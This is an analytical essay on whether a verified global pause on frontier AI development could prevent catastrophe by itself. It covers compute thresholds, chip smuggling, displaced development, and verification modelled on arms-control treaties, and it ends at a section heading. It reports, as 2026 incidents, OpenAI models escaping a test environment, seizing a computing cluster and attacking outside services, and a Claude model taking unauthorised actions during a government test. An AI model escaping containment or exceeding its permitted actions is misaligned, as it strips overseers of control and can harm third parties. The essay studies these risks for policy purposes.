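# Whether a global pause on AI development could prevent catastrophe on its own

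## What a global pause is and what it is being asked to do

A global pause on AI development is an agreement among all countries able to build the most capable AI systems to stop training or developing systems beyond a set level. People may keep using existing systems. The parties can set the level by amount of computation, measured ability or type of research, and can agree on a fixed term or a condition for starting again. No such pause is in force, but during 2026 the idea spread from outside campaigners to the companies that build the systems. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

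In this debate, catastrophe mostly means severe harm that nobody can undo. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists attacks that defences would come too late to stop, such as an engineered virus, as well as loss of control over AI systems and a concentration of power in whichever company gets far ahead. A small loss of control occurred in July 2026, when several unreleased models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The economic damage was minimal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm of AI agents that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe.

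### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist at a given time, and the work of building them. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the network text and other data, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earned a reward. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it.

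Training takes specialised chips, tens of thousands of them working in parallel and constantly exchanging results, which is why developers pack them into data centres with fast internal links. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and fifty trillion tokens therefore needs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The H100, a chip from Nvidia that serves as the usual unit for adding up chips of different kinds, manages about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, or roughly 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A hundred thousand H100s would finish the run in about three months. Ten thousand would need well over two years. A developer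 short of chips can thus pay in time, up to a point.

Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, the computing power available to a project. This is called algorithmic progress, and AI systems now contribute to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how much of the company's own work Claude already does, describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and asked to make it run faster with the same result. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. But algorithmic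 progress would still weaken a pause that relies on a fixed compute limit. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a ceiling fixed in FLOP would allow a model that would have needed eight times the ceiling at signing.

Compute is still the usual target for controls because data and methods are harder to restrict. Data is easy to copy, and methods spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Chips are physical objects that few firms can make, and large numbers of them need buildings and a great deal of electricity. A government can count them, restrict their sale and look for the places that house them. IFP recommends doing all three, through tighter chip controls, better tracking of where American chips go, and new ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute abroad. Even if AI systems came to design their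 own successors without human help (recursive self-improvement), Anthropic expects the pace to depend on the supply of compute and how quickly those systems found more efficient methods.

Tracking chips is an imperfect way to verify a pause. The same chips are used for training, inference and ordinary scientific computing, so having them proves little about what their owner is doing. Anthropic says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

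### Pauses, slowdowns, conditional halts and prohibitions

People use "pause" loosely. In the strict sense, a pause stops development above the agreed level but allows inference to continue, and it is expected to end. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower rate. "Pacing", the word company leaders now favour, usually means a slowdown. Amodei writes that it involves companies taking enough time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators to confirm this, but does not involve halting training or technical progress.

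A conditional halt stops work when an event specified in advance occurs. IFP, which finds "pacing" vague, proposes something like this. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push its chips and staff towards inference, new applications or safety research. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, so the proposal is far from a freeze. Anthropic once had its own conditional halt, a pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't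 actually help anyone".

A prohibition has no built-in end, so development stays illegal until the parties agree otherwise, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restart it. Some bans also restrict more than any pause would. A recent proposal to outlaw AI data centres, which IFP gives as an example of badly designed policy, would block the use of new chips for inference as well as for training.

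Who stops matters just as much. A single company can stop immediately, as two did in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Neither pause bound anyone else, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of such ad hoc decisions.

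A single country could stop all the companies under its law, but people disagree about whether the United States should do so without China. Amodei opposes it because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause on AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Under this proposal, the United States would then negotiate an international deal along the lines of Plan A in the group's AI 2040 scenario or the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as its lead allowed.

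The case for including everyone rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. If one laboratory stops while its rival continues, the rival takes the lead. josefely uses this reasoning to explain why a one-sided slowdown does not work. Verification changes the calculation because each side can then make its own restraint depend on the other's without relying on the other's word.

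### The calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That is a fair point about alignment research but a less convincing one about monitoring. Anthropic notes that the verification regimes for earlier arms treaties took decades to build. Work on one for AI could have begun in 2023, regardless of what the models could do.

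Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates the change among the companies to June 4, 2026, when Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic made the call in *When AI builds itself*, which also disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. Anthropic wanted the option to slow or pause so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up, provided that several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms and could each verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also need to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges disputes. Anthropic expected to join a pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers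 stopped too. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the arrangement could not survive without both the United States and China. Others doubted Anthropic's motive because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before.

On July 28, employees of the frontier companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the American government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They do not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

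Amodei's essay of September 12 turned the letter's request into a plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones to the extent that they could verify compliance. The essay also urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing responded more to this than to the plan for coordination. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

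By the end of November, Amodei seemed to have ruled out a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". About a week later, he said that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "we should do it". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports the same condition and a warning against delays by the United States alone. The two statements are only partly consistent. A pause that really bound China would answer his fear that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, but not his objection that a halt would forgo great benefits. He also thought such a pause very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last, but still worth attempting.

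China neither accepted nor refused the pause proposal in its reply, which The News International reported on December 8 in *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a governance framework based on broad consensus, and spoke of finding the appropriate level of regulation. She did not commit China to halting any development or allowing verification. Trump has rejected a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge.

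### What it means to carry the whole burden

A pause is acting on its own when it is the only barrier to catastrophe, so if it fails, nothing else protects the world. The pause here includes the agreement, the monitoring that checks it and whatever the parties do to enforce it. Alignment research, the protection of model parameters against theft, and defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses are separate barriers, which could still work after someone had built a dangerous system. The pause fails if someone breaks the agreement and gets away with it, or if everyone complies but the harm comes from something the agreement never covered, such as a system that already existed on the day of signing.

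A pause leaves more risk if it is the only barrier to catastrophe than if a second barrier backs it up. Let p be the chance that, over some period, the pause fails in a way that would end in catastrophe if nothing else intervened. With no other barrier, the risk of catastrophe is p. A second barrier that fails in a fraction q of those cases lowers the risk to p × q. If p is 10% and q is 20%, the risk falls from 10% to 2%. In practice q may be high, because a state determined enough to evade inspectors may be able to get past other safeguards too. The chance that the pause fails also grows with its length. A pause with a 2% chance of failing in any one year has about a 33% chance of failing at some point in twenty years. None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk.

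A pause meant to allow time for other work faces an easier test, because it only has to last until that work is ready. Even if it collapses after two years, those years were useful if somebody used them. The company pauses of 2026 are a small example. OpenAI responded to its incident with monitoring tools that alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and halt the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. Training then resumed with an extra barrier in place.

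Most of the 2026 proposals ask for this more modest kind of pause or slowdown. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to advance alignment, and his November outline for legislation combines pacing with four other measures: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. IFP wants money for cyber and biological defences at the same time. But the modest version can turn into the demanding one if the other work goes slowly. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, since nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align an AI far more capable than humans. As long as that remained true, and to the extent that other defences were weak, the pause would be nearly the only safeguard. The question is therefore whether the world could rely on a global pause, with its monitoring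 and enforcement but no other safeguard, to prevent an AI catastrophe.

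## The argument that a pause stops only part of the danger

A pause could fail even if every government that signed it kept its word, because someone outside it might carry on. Critics of a pause make this argument, and so do many supporters when they insist that every country must join. It has four premises:

1. A pause binds only where people observe it or somebody enforces it.
2. Development can move to places that the pause does not reach, or start there.
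3. Work in those places can reach a dangerous capability while the pause lasts.
4. One such project is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Almost by definition, a pause binds only where people observe or enforce it, although enforcement can reach well beyond the countries that sign. A government that stays out still needs chips, which members can refuse to sell. But some development could move elsewhere, since any pause short of universal leaves somebody free to continue, and supporters of a pause mostly grant that one project would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether work outside the pause would be large and fast enough to become dangerous before the pause ended.

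Development could continue despite a pause in three ways. A company could move openly to a country outside the agreement, where its work would be legal. A company or government could run a covert project at a hidden site inside a member state. A developer could also use distributed training, with chips spread over many small sites that attract no attention. Avoiding detection would make covert and distributed projects smaller or slower. A company that relocates would not have to hide, but it would need a government willing to host it and enough chips in that country.

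### Moving data centres abroad

No country has tried to halt frontier AI within its borders, but an American bill has started an argument about what would happen if one did. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed new laws. Those laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers, and limit data centres' effects on electricity bills, the climate and local communities. The bill defines an AI data centre as any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts with the densely powered racks or liquid cooling that AI hardware tends to need.

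Senator Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Companies could still train AI in the data centres they already have, so it is not strictly a pause. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who want a global ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), oppose the bill partly for that reason. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, they expect companies to put their money into better methods instead of new data centres. To show how much methods can improve, they cite an estimate that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73.

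They also expect American companies to build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates or China. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, reached a similar conclusion. He called the proposal "idiocy" and warned that it would only give adversaries such as China an advantage (Deseret News, 2026).

The main evidence that building goes elsewhere comes from Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 over concerns about energy and land. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge writes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that construction in the region continued, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also cites a projection that data centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. Land, electricity and cooling are available in many countries, so no government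 can control them as it might control weapons-grade uranium.

Singapore is a limited guide, though. Its government wanted fewer data centres on its own land but did not try to stop its neighbours from building them, and nobody was restricting the supply of chips to the region. The example is good evidence that companies will build data centres elsewhere when they can get chips there, but much weaker evidence about a pause whose members also control the chips.

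Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House version, anticipated the objection. Their bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, if the buyer meant to use them in an AI data centre or for large-scale training or deployment. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would at first cut off nearly every country. Purser agrees that the United States has significant leverage over advanced chips but thinks the bill would waste it, because it would tie chip sales to American labour and environmental priorities that have little to do with safety, and because long export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own supply.

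The bill had made little progress by July, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). At least 100 American localities had approved their own moratoriums by then, but Brookings expected these to have no effect on the national momentum behind projects already under way.

A developer may not need to move any chips. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in other countries, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A country that wanted to pause would therefore have to regulate what its companies and researchers did abroad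 as well as what anyone built at home.

### What chip smuggling shows about enforcement

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, which was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate's 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

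Epoch AI's researchers reached the estimate in two ways and blended the results. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The interval is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

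C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has looked at how the chips travel. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace three routes for the group:

- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came bundled inside much larger contracts.
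- Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has an opaque ownership structure with possible ties to China.

The confirmed purchases and shipments are tiny compared with Epoch AI's total, and 56 chips would be useless for training a frontier model. Kondi says the figures almost certainly understate the flow, because they include only chips that the records mention explicitly. National trade statistics suggest a much larger flow through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

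The criminal cases involve larger sums than the C4ADS shipments, though the charges are still allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men, one of them a co-founder of a server manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy auditors, and that two of them used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas before a government inspection. Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, reported that on September 30 the authorities arrested a Californian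 accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Neither transit country required an export licence.

In all these cases the United States was enforcing a rule that the destination country did not share. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise to customers, and Chinese police had no reason to stop them. The evidence shows that smugglers can evade a national rule on a large scale when the authorities in the destination country do not want to enforce it. It is much weaker evidence about a pause that China and the United States both enforced. Chinese customs officers could then report suspicious imports, the police could close the grey market, and a Chinese company could no longer openly use smuggled chips to train a model for sale.

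Part of the problem would remain even then. A government that secretly wanted to break the pause would not investigate its own suppliers, and inspectors in any country can mistake a replica for a working server. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would also still exist, in places the United States could not list. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that it would not be enough to monitor new chips and let the old ones shrink as a share of the total, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Their draft agreement, written at MIRI, would therefore have governments track down existing chips and bring any group larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility.

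### How much time a partial pause buys

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues also estimated how soon other developers would catch up during a partial pause. If the United States stopped alone, they thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

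These are times to reach the point where the leaders stopped. They are not times to catastrophe, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. The total delay also depends on how fast the follower can go once it has nobody to follow. Suppose the leaders would have reached a dangerous capability in D months if they had continued. The follower needs L months to reach the point where they stopped, and then covers the remaining distance at some fraction s of their speed, which takes D/s months. The pause has postponed the danger by

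delay = L + D/s − D

If L is 6 months and D is 24, a follower that matches the leaders' old speed arrives 6 months later than they would have. A follower that goes half as fast arrives 30 months later. (Only the six months comes from a source.)

The six-month figure for China still looks about right. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The gap may since have narrowed. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot's choice of benchmarks probably favours its own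 model, but a lead on a third of them would be surprising if the gap were very large.

China's access to chips has also changed. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, which is more capable than the H100, and a rule the next month allowed licences case by case. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips. If Nvidia sold them all, they would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make itself that year. More chips would mainly raise s, the speed at which Chinese developers could continue alone.

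The leading models have also become more capable. A Chinese company that caught up with the leaders in late 2025 would have had a model from before the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI. One that caught up today would have a model at least as capable as the one involved in that breakout. A six-month delay therefore provides less safety than it did when Scher and colleagues wrote, unless researchers have become correspondingly better at controlling such systems.

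Another argument is that a pause by the United States alone would last much longer than six months. *America First*, an essay from mid-2026, claims that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, slowing the American models might slow everyone without a treaty. *America First* calls this speculation and notes that Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American laboratories now use. The idea is compatible with the six-month estimate, because existing American models would stay in use during a pause and Chinese developers could keep copying them until they drew level. After that they would have nothing better to copy, and s might fall well below 1. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying, so relying on this effect would be risky.

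The estimate of a couple of years for a joint American and Chinese pause is harder to check. It may now be too long, because a developer in a third country could download one of the best open-weight models and improve it instead of starting from nothing. By Epoch AI's measure, these models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. That developer would still need enough chips and skilled people to get past the point where the leaders stopped.

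### Why stopping 99% of compute does not remove 99% of the risk

Some harms depend on a total, so a partial halt reduces them roughly in proportion. If countries responsible for 99% of a pollutant stopped emitting it, they would prevent about 99% of the new pollution. The danger from frontier AI depends much more on the single most advanced project. If several developers are working toward the same dangerous capability, the world reaches it when the fastest of them does. If all but one stop, the world reaches it when the remaining developer does, which could be soon or decades away regardless of the percentage stopped.

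A pause that covered 99% of the world's AI compute could still leave someone able to train a frontier model faster than many companies can today. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 1% was about 220,000. A single project with that many could finish the trillion-parameter training run described earlier in under six weeks.

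How the remaining chips are divided matters just as much. If a hundred owners each had 2,200 H100-equivalents and could not pool them, each would need more than ten years for the same run. The total compute outside a pause is therefore a poor measure of risk without an estimate of how much one developer could bring together.

Even small holdings become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the run would need one twenty-seventh of the computation, and the owner of 2,200 H100-equivalents could finish it in about five months. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because developers make much of it by running experiments on large computers. But it can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer,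 the neural network design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. They would therefore restrict research into better methods as well as large training runs.

A pause that stops only some developers can reduce the chance of catastrophe, as well as delay it, if a dangerous system does not always cause one. Suppose ten developers would each build such a system, and each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of it with catastrophic results. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 65%. Stopping nine of them would reduce it to 10%, even if the tenth were not delayed at all. Scher and colleagues would reject the 10% figure for each developer, because they think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that any actor building one, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If they are right and the chance of catastrophe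 is close to 100% for each project, stopping nine of the ten would do little more than delay the catastrophe.

### Who would carry on, and with what chips

The people who continued during a pause might also be less careful than the people who stopped. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in 2023, predicting that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Illegal laboratories would train their models on rented computers in countries outside the pause. The researchers least concerned about safety would be the first to join foreign companies, and could work for them remotely. Governments outside the agreement would encourage investment in AI to get ahead during the pause.

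The selection effect she describes is plausible, since a developer willing to break or avoid a safety rule probably cares less about safety. Suppose that, in the example of ten developers, the one who carried on had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The pause would then have reduced the total risk from about 65% to 50%, a much smaller gain. It might even increase the risk if the original developers were careful enough. If each of the ten had only a 2% chance, their combined risk would have been about 18%, well below the 50% risk under the pause.

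Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would not be international and would leave chip development alone. Her prediction therefore applies most strongly to a pause by one country or a few allies. She argued separately against a global pause, saying that governments were unlikely to agree to one and that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

Chips are the main reason to think displaced work would have few places to go. Researchers can take jobs in another country or work remotely, but they would still need tens of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Even China has no data centre comparable to the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest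 in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Few firms can make advanced chips, so a coalition that controlled the supply could track new chips from the factory and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues propose also withholding chipmaking equipment, imposing sanctions and, if a country still pursued superintelligence, disrupting its work. Belrose warned that a pause would create this temptation to use force against outsiders.

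The supply argument works better for future chips than for existing ones. If the United States has 72% of the compute and China 10%, the rest of the world has about 18%. That share of the 22 million H100-equivalents of 2025 would be around four million, far more than one frontier project needs. These chips are spread across many countries and owners, and some belong to American companies, which would have to obey American law. But a government that stayed out of the agreement, in the Gulf for example, could take over the data centres on its territory and begin without any new chips. To prevent this, a coalition would have to bring such countries in before the pause began, or at least know where their chips were and how many one developer could gather.

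## What monitoring must achieve to count as robust

No monitoring system can catch every violation, so a standard has to specify which violations matter and how soon inspectors must find them. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms adviser, gave the Senate such a standard for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1980s to eliminate their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He defined verification as effective if, when the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States could detect it in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) takes the wording from a 1992 report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

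*INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze conceded the Soviets could hide some missiles in their vast territory. But he thought that a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and would become less reliable over time because the Soviets could not flight-test it. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told the same committee that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force", the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. In 1992 the Secretary of State added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations too small to be an immediate danger.

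Somebody then has to decide what counts as significant. When the Senate was considering two nuclear testing treaties in 1990, the Senate Intelligence Committee had the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assess how much Soviet evasion would matter militarily. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses fixed figures. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

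The IAEA bases its deadline for detecting a diversion on how long it estimates a country would need to turn the material into bomb components. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, spent reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Inspectors therefore have to check stored plutonium much more often than fresh reactor fuel. An advisory group proposed figures of this kind in 1977, along with target probabilities for detection and false alarms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the group offered them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

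### Stopping a covert project in time

For an AI pause, Nitze's test becomes an inequality:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of a covert project until the other parties have good evidence of it. Response time is how long they then need to stop it. Breakout time is how long the project needs, from its start, to reach a dangerous capability. Monitoring is robust only if detection and response together take less time than breakout. Suppose breakout takes 18 months and governments need six months to confirm the evidence, agree on what to do and shut the project down. Monitoring then has to find the project within 12 months. If detection took 15 months, the shutdown would come three months after the project reached a dangerous capability.

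North Korea shows why response time belongs in the inequality. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the first inspections there found the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy did not stop it from building a bomb. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* similarly argued that American governments had failed to respond effectively to Soviet violations of earlier treaties and so let the Soviets keep the gains.

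Monitoring of a pause is robust if it would very probably expose any covert project large enough to matter while the parties still had time to stop it. It has to cover undeclared sites as well as declared ones, work against a state that is trying to cheat, and keep working for as long as the pause lasts. It also has to raise few enough false alarms and reveal few enough secrets that the parties keep accepting it.

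The AI equivalent of a significant quantity is the smallest amount of compute with which a covert project could reach a dangerous capability during the pause. Governments have not agreed on a figure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checks between rival states, leaves open the scale at which cheating becomes consequential. Any figure would also need regular revision, because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time, whereas physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues use, a threshold of 9,000 chips at signing would have to drop to 1,000 two years later.

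Breakout time also shrinks as a pause goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries with a similar inequality, except that the deadline is the moment when the cheating country catches up with the one that stopped. In his example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. A monitoring system that took ten months to detect a violation would therefore be fast enough at the beginning but too slow a year later.

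Breakout time falls because Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months while both comply. The figures are illustrative, and a pause that also limited chip production would slow the decline. But better algorithms would still shorten breakout time even if nobody made another chip. As it shortens, the parties would have to pay for more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months, or nearly 32 months if the cost of monitoring is halved.

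### Declared and undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners report, and that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. For decades nuclear inspectors were good at checking the sites that countries had declared but bad at finding secret ones. The IAEA's standard safeguards concentrated on declared sites, and as far as Baker could establish, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from one of them. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, while under these safeguards, each built secret facilities that inspections did not reveal, and Iraq came close to making a bomb.

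A pause that relied on perfect audits of declared data centres would fail the standard for the same reason. After Iraq, governments strengthened the nuclear system with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker found no known major failure of safeguards where the protocol was in force. But those safeguards have faced very few serious attempts at evasion, and inspectors often take a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both a safeguards agreement and the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

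The INF Treaty did better, although its monitoring was also incomplete. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles, but it had also transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States learned of these only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own. This miss was tolerable by Nitze's test. The undeclared missiles amounted to about 4% of the number eliminated, and Hafemeister quotes the American government's conclusion that the treaty had on balance strengthened Western security.

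A similar miss could be disastrous under an AI pause, since one hidden project might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Its developers could also test their model in the building where they trained it, whereas the Soviets had to flight-test their missiles outdoors.

Inspectors also need a reliable starting count. During hearings on the INF Treaty, Senator Jesse Helms cited classified estimates that the Soviets might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they reported. The uncertainty about smuggled AI chips is proportionally larger, since Epoch AI's high estimate is more than five times its low estimate.

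### Determined cheats, false alarms and secrets

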